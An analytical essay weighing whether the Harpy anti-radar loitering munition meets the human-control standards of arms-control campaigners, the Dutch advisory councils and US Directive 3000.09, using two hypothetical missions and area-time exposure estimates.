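**Decoys.** Moyes treats unintended matches mainly as accidents, whereas Harpy's opponents can create them on purpose.

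Civilian lookalikes are a worse problem than their number suggests, because they transmit more. An air-traffic radar has to stay on, while an air-defence crew that fears attack keeps its radar off as much as possible. If the wide mission's box contains one of each, both match the library, and the military radar transmits 10 per cent of the time, there is a 90 per cent chance that only the civilian radar is on when Harpy arrives. Keeping the military radar off, the enemy's best defence against Harpy, would therefore make an attack on the civilian radar more likely.

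That example assumes a bad library, but a competent crew would check the library against the airport's radars before launch. *Target profiles* suggests making this kind of check compulsory by giving users a duty to understand everything that matches the profile, including non-military objects. Where matching civilian and military objects are mixed together, a treaty could prohibit the weapon's use or require measures to keep civilians out.

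The wide mission fails this rule if the airport's radar matches the library. If the radar doesn't match, the mission satisfies the rule even though its area includes towns, because the rule concerns the objects that trigger the weapon, not the people near them. The tight mission satisfies the rule as long as the desert contains no civilian radar.

### What a match proves

The Catalan peace institute ICIP makes a more basic objection in *Losing control of our humanity*. It says users of these weapons assume that a radar signal comes from an anti-aircraft installation, but detection alone doesn't establish that the source is a legitimate target. This is correct, but how reasonable the assumption is depends on the signal. If analysts have tied a distinctive signal to a single type of missile battery, a match is strong evidence, perhaps better than a pilot's glimpse of a vehicle from several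 kilometres away. A match with a common surveillance radar is much weaker evidence. Sari (2026) devotes a whole paper, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, to what the duty to verify a target requires of autonomous weapons, which remains an open question.

Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield, concedes that Harpy has a "weak form of discrimination", but objects that it can't tell a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. He presents this as a failure of distinction, though it is one only if the radar on the school is civilian. A radar that belongs to an air-defence unit is still a military objective on a school roof, and the danger to the children below is a question of proportionality.

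The correction doesn't help Harpy much. Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing a weapon that does less damage, and Harpy's warhead is small compared with most bombs. The hard problem is deciding whether to use force there at all, given what the attacker would gain and who would die. Somebody has to know about the school to decide that, and in the wide mission nobody does. *Target profiles* notes that knowing the immediate surroundings matters more when a warhead spreads blast and fragments than when it fires a single projectile.

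Moyes is sceptical that adding a camera and software to recognise schools or ambulances would solve the problem. The law presumes that things are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, but the software would protect only what it had been trained to recognise. An unmarked van carrying the wounded would get no protection. He also fears that commanders would use the feature as a reason to send weapons to places they know little about, so he proposes that they plan as if it didn't work. A Harpy with the software might then abort some bad strikes, but its crew couldn't cite the software to justify a mission over a wide area.

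### Is Harpy an anti-materiel weapon if it kills the crew?

Campaigners often distinguish weapons that target people from weapons that target objects, or materiel. A crewed radar is a hard case for that distinction, as it was for the ICRC's proposed ban.

Article 36 wants to prohibit target profiles that represent people, because a weapon using one reduces a person to a few data points and kills them for matching. *Target profiles* adds that this objection does not cover every weapon whose use harms people. On that reasoning, Harpy isn't anti-personnel, because it would attack an unattended radar in the same way and would not attack soldiers standing beside a radar that was switched off.

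The law on mines offers a precedent for regulating a weapon by what triggers it rather than by whom it kills. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines that a person's presence sets off, but not those designed for vehicles, although vehicles have drivers.

However, some of the reasons for protecting people from these weapons also apply to a radar's crew. Moyes's concern for soldiers who are already out of the fight covers a wounded radar operator. The paper also quotes the ICRC's view that it matters "how they are killed or injured", which the ICRC applies both to soldiers targeted by a weapon and to civilians put at risk by attacks on military targets. If it matters how a bystander is killed or injured, it is hard to see why it shouldn't matter for the operator sitting next to the antenna.

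A radar usually transmits because somebody has switched it on, so the transmission that triggers Harpy is also fairly good evidence that a crew is at work nearby. The library doesn't describe those people, but a commander who sends Harpy against a crewed radar knows that they are probably there.

"Anti-materiel" thus accurately describes what triggers Harpy, but it leaves out the harm the weapon can do to people. Human Rights Watch (2013) set apart automatic defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, which it described as being for defensive use against materiel. It had in mind targets such as incoming rockets, which have no crew. Harpy also attacks materiel, but it falls outside that exception because it is an offensive weapon and its targets often have crews.

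Rules based only on what triggers an attack will permit Harpy's use on both missions. A rule against autonomous attacks on anything with people inside or beside it would prohibit both, unless the commander knew that the crew was elsewhere. Article 36 does not propose such a rule, which would also cover attacks on tanks and warships.

### What PAX asks of the user

PAX has changed its criteria, and Harpy grades better under the newer ones. In 2017 Slijper wanted a person in the loop, on the principle that "a machine should never make life-or-death decisions". Harpy without a link fails that standard on any mission against a crewed radar.

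Six years later, Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, set out possible elements of a treaty, based on discussions within PAX and Stop Killer Robots. The user should have:

- a functional understanding of how the weapon works, especially of what might trigger it
- an understanding of the context in which it will operate
- the ability to limit the duration, the area and the types of target

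They would prohibit weapons that make any of this impossible, as well as weapons that target people. Functional understanding is roughly what a driver knows about a car. Harpy's crew can meet that standard on both missions by knowing which radars are in the library and what else might match.

The missions differ in how well the user understands the context. Kayser and Pletsch want the user to know whether civilians, civilian buildings and enemy units are present. The commander of the tight mission can reasonably judge this, but the commander of the wide mission has almost no basis for doing so. The limits must also be tight enough for the user to predict the effects, and six hours over two towns is too loose for that. So the wide mission fails and the tight one passes. None of the three tests requires a live link.

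Harpy's programming counts slightly in its favour because the crew has to plan every flight. Kayser and Pletsch prefer weapons that make the user set new limits for each mission to those with ready-made modes, because setting the limits forces people to think about them.

Kayser and Pletsch's account of older weapons is less favourable to Harpy. They say ship and base defences such as Goalkeeper and Phalanx have caused little controversy because these weapons stay in one place, their users are beside them and can see what is going on, and their target profiles are simple. Harpy shares only the simple profile. It flies far from its crew, over ground they can't see. Kayser and Pletsch conclude that mobile weapons need limits on time and area because mobility makes it harder to predict where and when they will strike.

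PAX doesn't describe the 2023 elements as final, and Kayser and Pletsch accept that other prohibitions may be necessary. They also still want the user to make a moral as well as a legal judgement. PAX could therefore take a stricter position on unsupervised weapons without contradicting what it has published, but the tests as written don't include one.

### Human Rights Watch and the coalition

Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in its early years, uses a more demanding definition. It defines meaningful human control as control over the selection and engagement of targets (Human Rights Watch, 2016). On a strict reading, neither mission meets this definition, because Harpy selects and engages the targets.

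The same document then quotes Article 36's explanation that such control covers when, where and how people use a weapon, against what or whom, and with what effects. A commander in the tight mission controls most of these within fairly narrow limits. Harpy therefore fares better under this explanation than under the definition it is meant to explain, though Human Rights Watch would probably prefer the strict reading.

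The coalition's goals have shifted too. The treaty proposed by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) was meant to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Peace News' *It’s time to stop the drift towards ‘Killer Robots’* summarises the campaign's aims as a treaty that would ban systems that target humans or that people can't effectively control, and place further controls on the rest. The ICRC's proposal uses the same two-tier model.

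Peace News adds that a human must exercise "oversight" of the weapon, understand how it functions and be aware of the consequences of using it. Both missions fail if oversight means watching the weapon work, but the tight mission passes if it means responsibility for a well-informed launch. The position Kayser and Pletsch developed with the coalition suggests the second, more lenient meaning.

The grades in the last two columns are derived from each group's criteria.

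| Group | Main requirement | Wide mission | Tight mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Four elements of control | Fail | Narrow pass |
| PAX, 2017 | A person in the loop | Fail | Fail |
| PAX, 2023 | Understand the weapon and the context, and limit its use | Fail | Pass |
| Human Rights Watch | Control over selecting and engaging targets | Fail | Fail on a strict reading |
| Stop Killer Robots | Effective control and human oversight | Fail | Depends on the meaning of oversight |

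### What the groups have published on Harpy

Slijper's 2017 survey for PAX, *Where to draw the line*, includes Harpy and quotes IAI's description of it as a "'fire and forget' autonomous weapon". PAX says in the introduction that it draws no conclusions from the levels of human control it describes, so Harpy's inclusion is not a verdict, despite the report's title. PAX also warns there that manufacturers use the word "autonomous" loosely.

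PAX came closer to a judgement two years later, when Slijper (2019) wrote in *Slippery Slope* that loitering munitions in particular "risk crossing the line into lethal autonomous weapons". His two examples are the Turkish Kargu and IAI's Mini Harpy. Mini Harpy is a strange choice, because IAI advertises that an operator can stop its attack at any stage, while the report later describes the original Harpy, which needs no operator, briefly and without criticism.

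The same report ranks IAI as a company of "high concern". PAX surveyed fifty arms manufacturers and put thirty in this category because they work on relevant technology and did not answer its questions meaningfully. The report lists several IAI products as examples, including Harpy. PAX is criticizing IAI's silence about its policy as much as its weapons, and the ranking is not a finding on Harpy.

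*Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), a paper for Stop Killer Robots and PAX, covers ten systems, including Mini Harpy but not Harpy. Kayser notes that a person normally approves Mini Harpy's strikes but that IAI also mentions a "fully autonomous" option, which probably means attacking without approval. That option may explain why PAX worries about Mini Harpy. But Kayser says he isn't arguing that all ten systems are autonomous weapons.

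Human Rights Watch has described Harpy but apparently has not judged it. The World (2016) quotes the group's description of the weapon as "a combination of an unmanned aerial vehicle and a cruise missile" that looks for hostile radar signals. When Human Rights Watch (2012) launched its first report on killer robots, it called fully autonomous weapons "future weapons" and asked governments to ban them pre-emptively.

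The word "pre-emptively" may help to explain the groups' caution. PAX also wanted a pre-emptive ban in 2017, which makes most sense if the weapons don't exist yet. Calling Harpy a killer robot would have meant asking several armies to give up a weapon they already owned, which is much harder. Article 36, by contrast, complained in 2017 that some states were writing the claim that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist yet" into their definitions to keep existing weapons out of the discussion.

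### Who says that Harpy has crossed the line?

None of these groups appears to have said so in as many words. Several have written about lines, but not about Harpy:

- Human Rights Watch (2024) says that fielding weapons without meaningful human control "crosses a dangerous line". The statement is general and comes from an article about Australia's policy.
- *The need for and elements of a new treaty*, a chapter posted by Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that fully autonomous weapons as a class "cross the threshold of acceptability".
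- In a joint appeal published by the ICRC, the "moral red line" is the autonomous targeting of humans by machines. The appeal warns that the world is dangerously close to crossing it, which implies that decades of Harpy have not done so.

Scholars and journalists make the sharper statements about Harpy. Amoroso and Tamburrini call its autonomy ethically and legally problematic. On the ICRC's blog, Ingvild Bode and Watts (2023) report that Harpy is "widely considered" an autonomous weapon and argue that loitering munitions set problematic precedents for human control. Common Dreams presents Harpy as already beyond the "semi-automated world of the drone". The Economist's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* calls the related Harop "very much the sort of thing" that disturbs the campaign, although Harpy would have been a better example because Harop has an operator.

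Sharkey comes closest to the full claim. He names Harpy, explains what it can't detect and calls for a ban on autonomous lethal targeting, but he doesn't say that Harpy had crossed the line he wanted to draw. In the same article he writes that all armed robots then in use had a person in the loop to apply lethal force. Harpy had been in service for years, so either he didn't count it as an armed robot or he overlooked it.

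### Testing the argument

No one source sets out the whole argument, but it is easy to assemble from the groups' criteria:

1. No human chooses the target that Harpy attacks.
2. If no human chooses the target, there is no meaningful human control.
3. Weapons without meaningful human control should be prohibited.
4. Harpy should therefore be prohibited, and states that use it have already crossed the line.

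The claim that no human chooses the target is true of the wide mission, where the crew chooses only a type of radar, an area and a period of time. It is only partly true of the tight mission, because the commander has one radar in mind.

The step from no choice to no control is the weakest. If control means control over selecting targets, as Human Rights Watch says, the step holds almost by definition. But by that definition, Phalanx and Iron Dome also lack human control when they select incoming rockets themselves, and neither Human Rights Watch nor PAX treats those systems as the problem. Campaigners could fix this by saying that control is missing only when nobody chooses the target and nobody can stop the attack. That test would exclude a supervised air-defence gun but still cover a Harpy with no link to an operator.

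The repaired version leaves open whether limits set in advance can replace a choice or a veto. Kayser and Pletsch, like Wood, accept that they can, and Article 36 comes close to accepting this for short missions. However, such limits protect civilians better than they protect a wounded radar operator.

The demand to **prohibit weapons without control** can refer to a weapon or to a way of using it. Kayser and Pletsch would ban weapons that people *cannot* use with meaningful human control. If the tight mission passes their tests, Harpy is not such a weapon, and only missions like the wide one would be illegal. Human Rights Watch describes the campaign's aim as a ban on systems that *operate* without control, which could cover Harpy on one mission and not on another. To justify banning Harpy itself, campaigners would have to show that no realistic mission can pass, or that armies can't be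 trusted to keep to the missions that do. The second argument is serious, since a Harpy limited to twenty minutes loses most of its military value, but it concerns enforcement rather than whether control is possible.

Lawyers who oppose a ban dispute the same step on different grounds. In *Out of the loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher call an outright ban insupportable in law and policy, and say that its supporters underestimate how far the law of armed conflict already controls these weapons.

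Some of the argument's appeal comes from an ambiguous term. Article 36 pointed out in 2017 that people use "lethal autonomous weapons systems" both for a broad category that includes acceptable weapons and for the unacceptable ones alone. Harpy is plainly an autonomous weapon in the broad sense, but that doesn't make it unacceptable. In the narrow sense, which PAX built into its definition of killer robots, calling a weapon autonomous already means judging it unacceptable. Anyone who argues that Harpy has crossed the line because it is widely seen as autonomous has switched from the broad sense to the narrow one.

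The idea of a line may be misleading. Kayser expects a series of steps that each reduce the human role a little, rather than a "watershed moment". If Harpy did cross a line, it did so decades before the campaign began, and it was a simple weapon that attracted little protest.

The campaign's best-known demand is a ban on weapons that target people, the subject of a separate Stop Killer Robots briefing (2023). This ban is probably the easiest part of a treaty to explain to the public, but a treaty that contained nothing else would permit both Harpy missions. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) warned that such a ban would not be enough. To stop the wide mission, the treaty would also need binding limits on time, area and surroundings, which China and Israel tried to weaken in Geneva.

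## Those who accept Harpy: United States policy, the Dutch view and the question of search area

Hardly anyone has published a defence of Harpy by name. The people who would accept it mostly write about autonomous weapons in general, so the following case combines claims from several sources:

1. People control Harpy, because a commander chooses the mission, the search area and the types of radar. Israel's delegate in Geneva described control over autonomous weapons in roughly these terms, and advisers to the Dutch government had done so in 2015.
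2. Harpy's targets are military. Even the ICRC, which in 2021 wanted all such weapons supervised, gives military radars as an example of a suitable target.
3. Armies have used similar weapons for decades. A retired US Air Force general makes this point: Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*.
4. Existing law and weapons reviews are enough. Deptula argues this too, and the lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher largely agree.

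Deptula mentions Harpy only once, in a list of loitering munitions, and doesn't judge it. The conclusion that Harpy is acceptable is therefore an inference from his premises.

### How well the premises hold

The claim about military targets is the easiest to defend. If the analysts who compile the library keep dual-use radars out of it, nearly everything that triggers Harpy will be a lawful target. Deptula goes further, arguing that autonomous weapons can't be indiscriminate because by definition they "can select targets". That doesn't follow, because a weapon selects by whatever criterion its users give it. By Deptula's reasoning, a mine that explodes under 10 kg of pressure would also be discriminate.

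Even a perfect library contains no information about whether an attack is proportionate, and Deptula's own experience shows why this matters. When he commanded the coalition force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, the Iraqi military put surface-to-air weapons next to sites that the law of war protects, knowing that the coalition would respect the law. Deptula had his crews drop inert bombs, which do damage by impact alone, because the coalition could not lawfully have used explosive ones.

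Deptula expects autonomy to improve such capabilities, but the story is closer to a counterexample for Harpy. He could choose an inert bomb because somebody knew where the weapons were and what was beside them. On the wide mission, Harpy would find the same battery by its radar signal and attack it with an explosive warhead, regardless of what was nearby.

The argument from precedent is weaker than it looks. Deptula's examples run from First World War torpedoes to the Javelin anti-tank missile and Iron Dome, but a soldier who fires a Javelin has already chosen the tank. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) sorts existing weapons by who chooses the target. It lists at least 30 countries with defensive systems that select targets under human supervision, but Harpy is the only operational loitering munition it identifies that selects targets without supervision.

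The closest precedent that Harpy's defenders mention is the American Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, a loitering weapon that the US Navy had in the 1980s and gave up in the 1990s. Two other American designs, Tacit Rainbow for attacking radars and LOCAAS for attacking tanks, never entered service. So the defenders rely largely on Harpy's own long service as a precedent. That service shows that states have tolerated the weapon, but not that they have found every use of it lawful.

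On **law and review**, Deptula notes that the United Nations General Assembly has called for rules and limits on autonomous weapons, and says the Pentagon's policy already supplies them. But that policy binds only the American armed forces. He also opposes new treaties because Russia and other combatants ignore the ones they have signed. That reasoning casts equal doubt on whether existing law is enough. His answer is deterrence, which is an argument for owning autonomous weapons but doesn't show that anyone will use them lawfully.

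Deptula adds that long loiter times can reduce mistakes, since an uncrewed aircraft can watch a target for as long as necessary. He means aircraft whose sensors can recognise the objects in view, which Harpy's seeker can't do.

### The Dutch view: control in the "wider loop"

The best-known defence of the claim that people control Harpy by planning its mission comes from the Netherlands. In 2015 two councils that advise the Dutch government, one on international affairs and one on international law, published a joint report on autonomous weapons. They looked at the whole process by which armed forces prepare an attack, which includes setting the aim, choosing targets and weapons, estimating civilian harm and deciding to launch. In their view, someone who makes informed decisions at those stages is in the "wider loop" and can have meaningful human control even if nobody can stop the weapon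 later. Most of the debate is instead about whether a person is in the loop when the weapon selects and attacks a target.

The councils' definition of an autonomous weapon comes very close to describing a Harpy without a link. Under that definition, a person decides to deploy the weapon, it attacks targets that match preset criteria, and nobody can stop the attack once it has begun.

This reasoning clearly favours the tighter of the two missions, because its commander can estimate the effects of a strike. The wide mission also has a planning stage, so its commander could claim to be in the wider loop. But the decisions have to be informed, and they can't be when the search area covers two towns. The wide mission therefore probably fails, although a lenient reader could pass it.

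The main objection, as in the argument from loiter time, is that plans become outdated. The list of radar types and the size of the blast will be the same after six hours, but the positions of trucks, patients and market traders will have changed. Planning is therefore a good way to control what triggers Harpy, but not who is nearby when it strikes.

A defender of the Dutch view can reply that armies already accept this problem. Scharre and Horowitz note that some cruise missiles fly for several hours, and their users may have no live view of the target before impact. They rely instead on the nature of the target and the likely civilian harm at its location. This is a fair reply, but a cruise missile normally goes to a place that someone has chosen. Planners can study that place, learn when people are usually there, and time the strike to avoid them. Harpy's planners would need to do this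 for the whole search area.

A commander can also repeat the planning. Harpy's launch truck carries eighteen weapons, so instead of sending one for six hours, a commander could send one every twenty minutes and decide each time using the latest information. If no radar came on, this would use all eighteen weapons to do the work of one, and the towns would still be in the box. Plans therefore go stale partly because of the expense of using more weapons, and much of Harpy's appeal is that one decision and one weapon can cover six hours.

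### Scharre's comparison of Harpy and HARM

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. He compares Harpy with HARM, the American anti-radiation missile, because the two do the same job with the same kind of sensor. These are his figures as Brookings reports them from *Army of None*, with the last row and column calculated from them:

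| | HARM | Harpy | Harpy relative to HARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4.5 minutes from launch to impact | 2.5 hours of search | 33 times as long |
| Distance | 90 km | Over 480 km | At least 5 times as far |
| Implied speed | 1,200 km/h | About 190 km/h | About a sixth |

The area each weapon searches is its distance multiplied by the width of the strip its seeker covers, which isn't public. If both strips were 20 km wide, HARM would search 1,800 square kilometres and Harpy 9,600. Multiplying each area by the weapon's time in the air gives Harpy almost 180 times the exposure of HARM. The ratio is the same for any strip width, as long as both weapons share it.

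Scharre's test is nevertheless whether a person has chosen the particular target, rather than a set number of minutes or kilometres. Scharre and Horowitz explain this with the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War that homed on the sound of propellers. It ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on its seeker. Crews found a ship first, aimed at it, and relied on the seeker to correct the aim, because a torpedo fired into the open sea to look for ships would almost always have been wasted.

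HARM works in much the same way. It doesn't have time to wait for a radar to appear, so a pilot normally fires it at one that is already known. Because its flight time is short and its range is limited, it will probably hit the radar the pilot meant. With Harpy, according to Scharre and Horowitz, the user knows only the class of target and the general area. They therefore class homing missiles as weapons with a human "in the loop", even if nobody can recall them after launch, and Harpy as a weapon with the human "out of the loop".

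Scharre and Horowitz classify Harpy without condemning it. They call weapons like it "rare exceptions" and say that their paper doesn't examine the legal and moral issues in detail. They do write that homing weapons aimed at chosen targets raise no substantively new issues, which suggests that Harpy might raise some, but they don't develop the point.

The tight mission does not fit neatly into Scharre and Horowitz's categories. The commander has a particular radar in mind, as a HARM pilot does, and the small box makes Harpy likely to hit it. But Harpy may spend twenty minutes waiting for a signal, and they say that homing munitions are not used to loiter until a target arrives. They would probably still call Harpy autonomous on this mission, though the practical difference from HARM is small.

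### How Directive 3000.09 would classify Harpy

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version, so the current text is still the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023.

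The directive doesn't name Harpy, so Harpy's classification depends on the definitions in the directive's glossary, which appears in AGORA's unofficial copy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The glossary defines autonomous weapons much as the Geneva text does. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a particular model of tank does not.

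Harpy's library is a list of radar models, so on the wide mission Harpy is clearly autonomous. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, also says Harpy was "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's technical definition.

The case for calling the tight mission semi-autonomous is stronger. The glossary's definition of the term includes "fire and forget" missiles that find their target after launch, provided the users' procedures maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A commander could argue that a 5 km box of desert with one known radar meets this condition.

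Just Security describes a similar case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The definitions don't settle whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, since it might attack tanks that were never part of the formation. Harpy raises the same problem if the radar it was sent to attack has driven away and another of the same type switches on.

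The argument about the tight mission probably doesn't affect whether Harpy needs approval. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no mode intended to work autonomously, and IAI sells Harpy to hunt targets by type. An army might reply that the buyer's intention counts, not the manufacturer's. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone but that their users still make the final decision to attack, so policy can make a capable weapon semi-autonomous in practice. With a Harpy that has no link, nobody makes that final decision, so the reply is unconvincing.

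### What review Harpy would need

Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

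The directive requires one approval to develop a weapon and another to field it, so if the Pentagon bought finished Harpys from IAI, it would probably need only the approval for fielding.

The directive's exemptions would not spare Harpy the senior review. One covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack, but Harpy is an offensive weapon and nobody supervises it. Another covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which plainly doesn't include an exploding drone. The directive also doesn't apply to mines. Harpy resembles an airborne mine in some ways, but nothing in the text suggests that this exclusion covers aircraft.

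The officials would review the weapon and how the armed forces plan to use it, not each mission. The grades below are for plans that consist of missions like one of the two invented ones.

| Requirement | Missions like the wide one | Missions like the tight one |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the time and area that the commander intends, or stop | Pass | Pass |
| Account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets | Probable fail | Probable pass |
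| Work as expected against an enemy's countermeasures | Unknown | Unknown |
| Show operators the weapon's status and let them deactivate functions | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Allow appropriate levels of human judgment | Doubtful | Probable pass |

The time and area requirement means that Harpy must stay within whatever limits its commander sets, but it doesn't cap those limits. If the commander sets a search of 2,500 square kilometres for six hours, Harpy complies by staying inside that area and destroying itself when the time is up.

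The requirement to account for risks to non-targets would limit the wide mission. The glossary counts unacceptable collateral damage as an "unintended engagement", so a strike on the right radar would still be one if it caused unacceptable damage nearby. The directive also says that minimising failures does not mean removing all risk by never attacking, which gives the reviewers some discretion.

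Countermeasures include decoys and spoofing, so the Pentagon would have to measure how often a fake emitter fools Harpy. That information isn't public, so nobody outside the manufacturer and its customers can grade Harpy on this requirement.

The requirement for **feedback and deactivation** is harder to interpret. On a strict reading, a Harpy without a data link fails because operators receive no information from it after launch and can't turn it off. On a looser reading, it passes if the ground station shows its status and has clear controls until launch. The looser reading is probably right, since the directive also covers fire-and-forget missiles, which would fail the strict one. A separate principle for artificial intelligence calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways, but a weapon that compares signals with a stored list may not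 count as artificial intelligence.

Approval to use Harpy in the desert wouldn't automatically extend to the towns. Commanders must use each weapon consistently with how it was tested and approved, and a Harpy modified for a substantially different environment would need a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if the need is urgent.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" demands

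The directive's central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and Just Security says the phrase has no agreed definition elsewhere either. In 2016 the United States told the United Nations that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the circumstances.

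The rule does not require a person in the loop. A former official whose office rewrote the directive complains in War on the Rocks that both sides misread the original. Campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was hoarding killer robots, while many people inside it believed the policy prohibited autonomous weapons. Just Security says that a natural reading of the directive doesn't currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. The directive's text supports the former official, since setting up an approval process for weapons it banned would make little sense.

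Under United States policy, judgement before launch can count towards the human judgement required. Reviewers must check that a design allows enough of it "in the envisioned planning and employment processes", which is close to the Dutch idea of a wider loop. The commander of the tight mission judges one attack in one place, which is probably sufficient, but on the wide mission the commander judges a general policy of attacking listed radars, and whether that is appropriate depends on the reviewer.

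According to Just Security, how much human judgement is appropriate depends partly on the time available to engage. This slightly weakens the case for Harpy. Iron Dome's operators have seconds, so nobody can expect them to deliberate over every rocket. A Harpy mission lasts hours, and an operator with a working link could use that time to deliberate. Harpy operates without a link because links cost money and the enemy can jam them, which are practical reasons but a different excuse from lack of time.

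### A review that may never have happened

The case for acceptance relies on weapons reviews, but there is little evidence of how the US senior review works in practice. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the US directive an inadequate response to the risks. It reports that no weapon was known to have gone through the review as of 2019, and that an official declined to comment on this in January 2023. Breaking Defense reports that no weapon had been required to undergo the review by 2019. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the policy to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

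An unused review could mean that the Pentagon was cautious and proposed nothing that needed approval, or that officials classified weapons to avoid the process. Either way, nobody can cite an approved weapon like Harpy to show what the reviewers demanded.

The 2026 order may also change the standard. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as US senator Ruben Gallego notes in a letter to the Pentagon (Gallego (2026)). Gallego doubts that 90 days leave enough time for analysis and asks how the new version will prevent friendly fire. That question matters for Harpy, which recognises a radar's type but not its owner. However, Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that commanders at every level remain personally accountable under the order, which would make it harder for the commander of a wide mission to blame the machine.

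### The argument from search area

Neither the Dutch view nor the directive sets a maximum search area. The argument for a maximum is that a commander who must be sure every possible strike is lawful has to know something about every place where a strike could happen. A larger area contains more such places, so the same number of drones and analysts cannot examine each one as closely.

Loiter time matters because conditions change after launch. A larger search area adds a separate danger, because it is more likely to contain a civilian radar, a decoy or a hospital from the start.

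Multiplying area by time gives a rough measure of exposure. The wide mission comes to 15,000 square-kilometre-hours and the tight one to about 8.3, hence the ratio of 1,800. The measure also works for variations on the two missions:

| Mission | Area (km²) | Time | Exposure (km²-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide mission | 2,500 | 6 hours | 15,000 |
| Wide box, short search | 2,500 | 20 minutes | 833 |
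| Desert box, long search | 25 | 6 hours | 150 |
| Tight mission | 25 | 20 minutes | 8.3 |
| Box of the same size over a town | 25 | 20 minutes | 8.3 |

On these numbers, cutting the wide mission's search area to that of the desert box reduces exposure more than cutting its search time to twenty minutes. A treaty that limited only search time would leave much of the exposure in place.

The measure is only illustrative because, as the last two rows show, it gives the same score to a search over a town and one over empty desert, although the search over the town puts thousands of people at risk. Exposure also depends on how many civilians are present and how many emitters could match the library. If the wide box averages 100 people per square kilometre and the desert has one person per 100 square kilometres, density differs by a factor of 10,000 and exposure in person-hours by a factor of 18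 million. Person-hours are still a crude measure, because only people near a matching emitter are in danger, and most people in either town are not near one.

The wide mission has 1,800 times the exposure of the tight one but not necessarily 1,800 times the harm, partly because a Harpy can strike only once. If, for illustration, every square-kilometre-hour carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a strike that the commander wouldn't have wanted, the chance of such a strike would be about 78 per cent on the wide mission and 0.08 per cent on the tight one, a ratio of a little over 900. The real ratio could be lower, because a Harpy that finds the intended radar early stops being a danger to anything else, or much higher, because unwanted strikes are more likely over towns.

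The surroundings can therefore matter more than the size of the search area. If the two towns together cover 40 square kilometres, excluding them would reduce the search area by less than 2 per cent but remove most of the people from it. Halving the search area would halve the exposure figure but might leave both towns inside.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, thinks that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as the open ocean or high altitude, but not in close combat on the ground, where they can't replace human judgement. He draws on his experience leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, where he authorised fire on the wrong location, wounding two of his own men, although all his information had supported the decision. He doesn't discuss Harpy, which is hard to classify this way because it searches among radio signals, where there may be little clutter,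 but its warhead explodes on the ground, where there may be a lot.

Supporters of Harpy could accept a limit on area without giving up their case, since a commander who chooses a small box is exercising the control they say exists. But a mobile radar may not stay in a small box for long. A truck driving at 40 km/h from the centre of the tight mission's box can leave it in about four minutes. To cover everywhere the truck could have reached in a straight line, Harpy would need to search about 140 square kilometres after ten minutes, 1,250 after half an hour and 5,000 after an hour, which is twice the size of the wide box. A commander whose sighting is an hour old must send Harpy over an area that large, search a smaller area and risk finding nothing, or locate the radar again before launching.

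## Harpy beside its supervised relatives, and its record in use

A commander with a data link can also deal with an outdated sighting by sending the weapon to search a large area and deciding whether to attack once it has found something. IAI sells two relatives of Harpy that allow this. Harop is about as heavy as the original Harpy and carries a camera. Mini Harpy weighs a little over a third as much and carries both a camera and a radiation seeker.

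### What the operators can do

According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a Harop operator can intervene at four points. The operator sets the area where the weapon waits, can redirect it in flight, inspects the target on video before authorising an attack, and can call off the dive. After an abort, the same Harop can attack again. Harpy's crew can only set the area where the weapon waits.

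Knowing whether a weapon was a Harpy or a Harop is not enough to tell whether a person decided to attack. TWZ's *Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones Launched By India By The Dozens, Pakistan Claims* reports that Harop can also use a radiation seeker to attack radars on its own. Bode and Watts think Harop may be capable of attacking without human assessment, even though IAI presents it as having a person in the loop. Around 2000, IAI developed an add-on data link for Harpy so that someone could designate its targets remotely. It is unclear which customers bought the link, and IAI's current page on Harpy mentions neither a data link nor an abort function.

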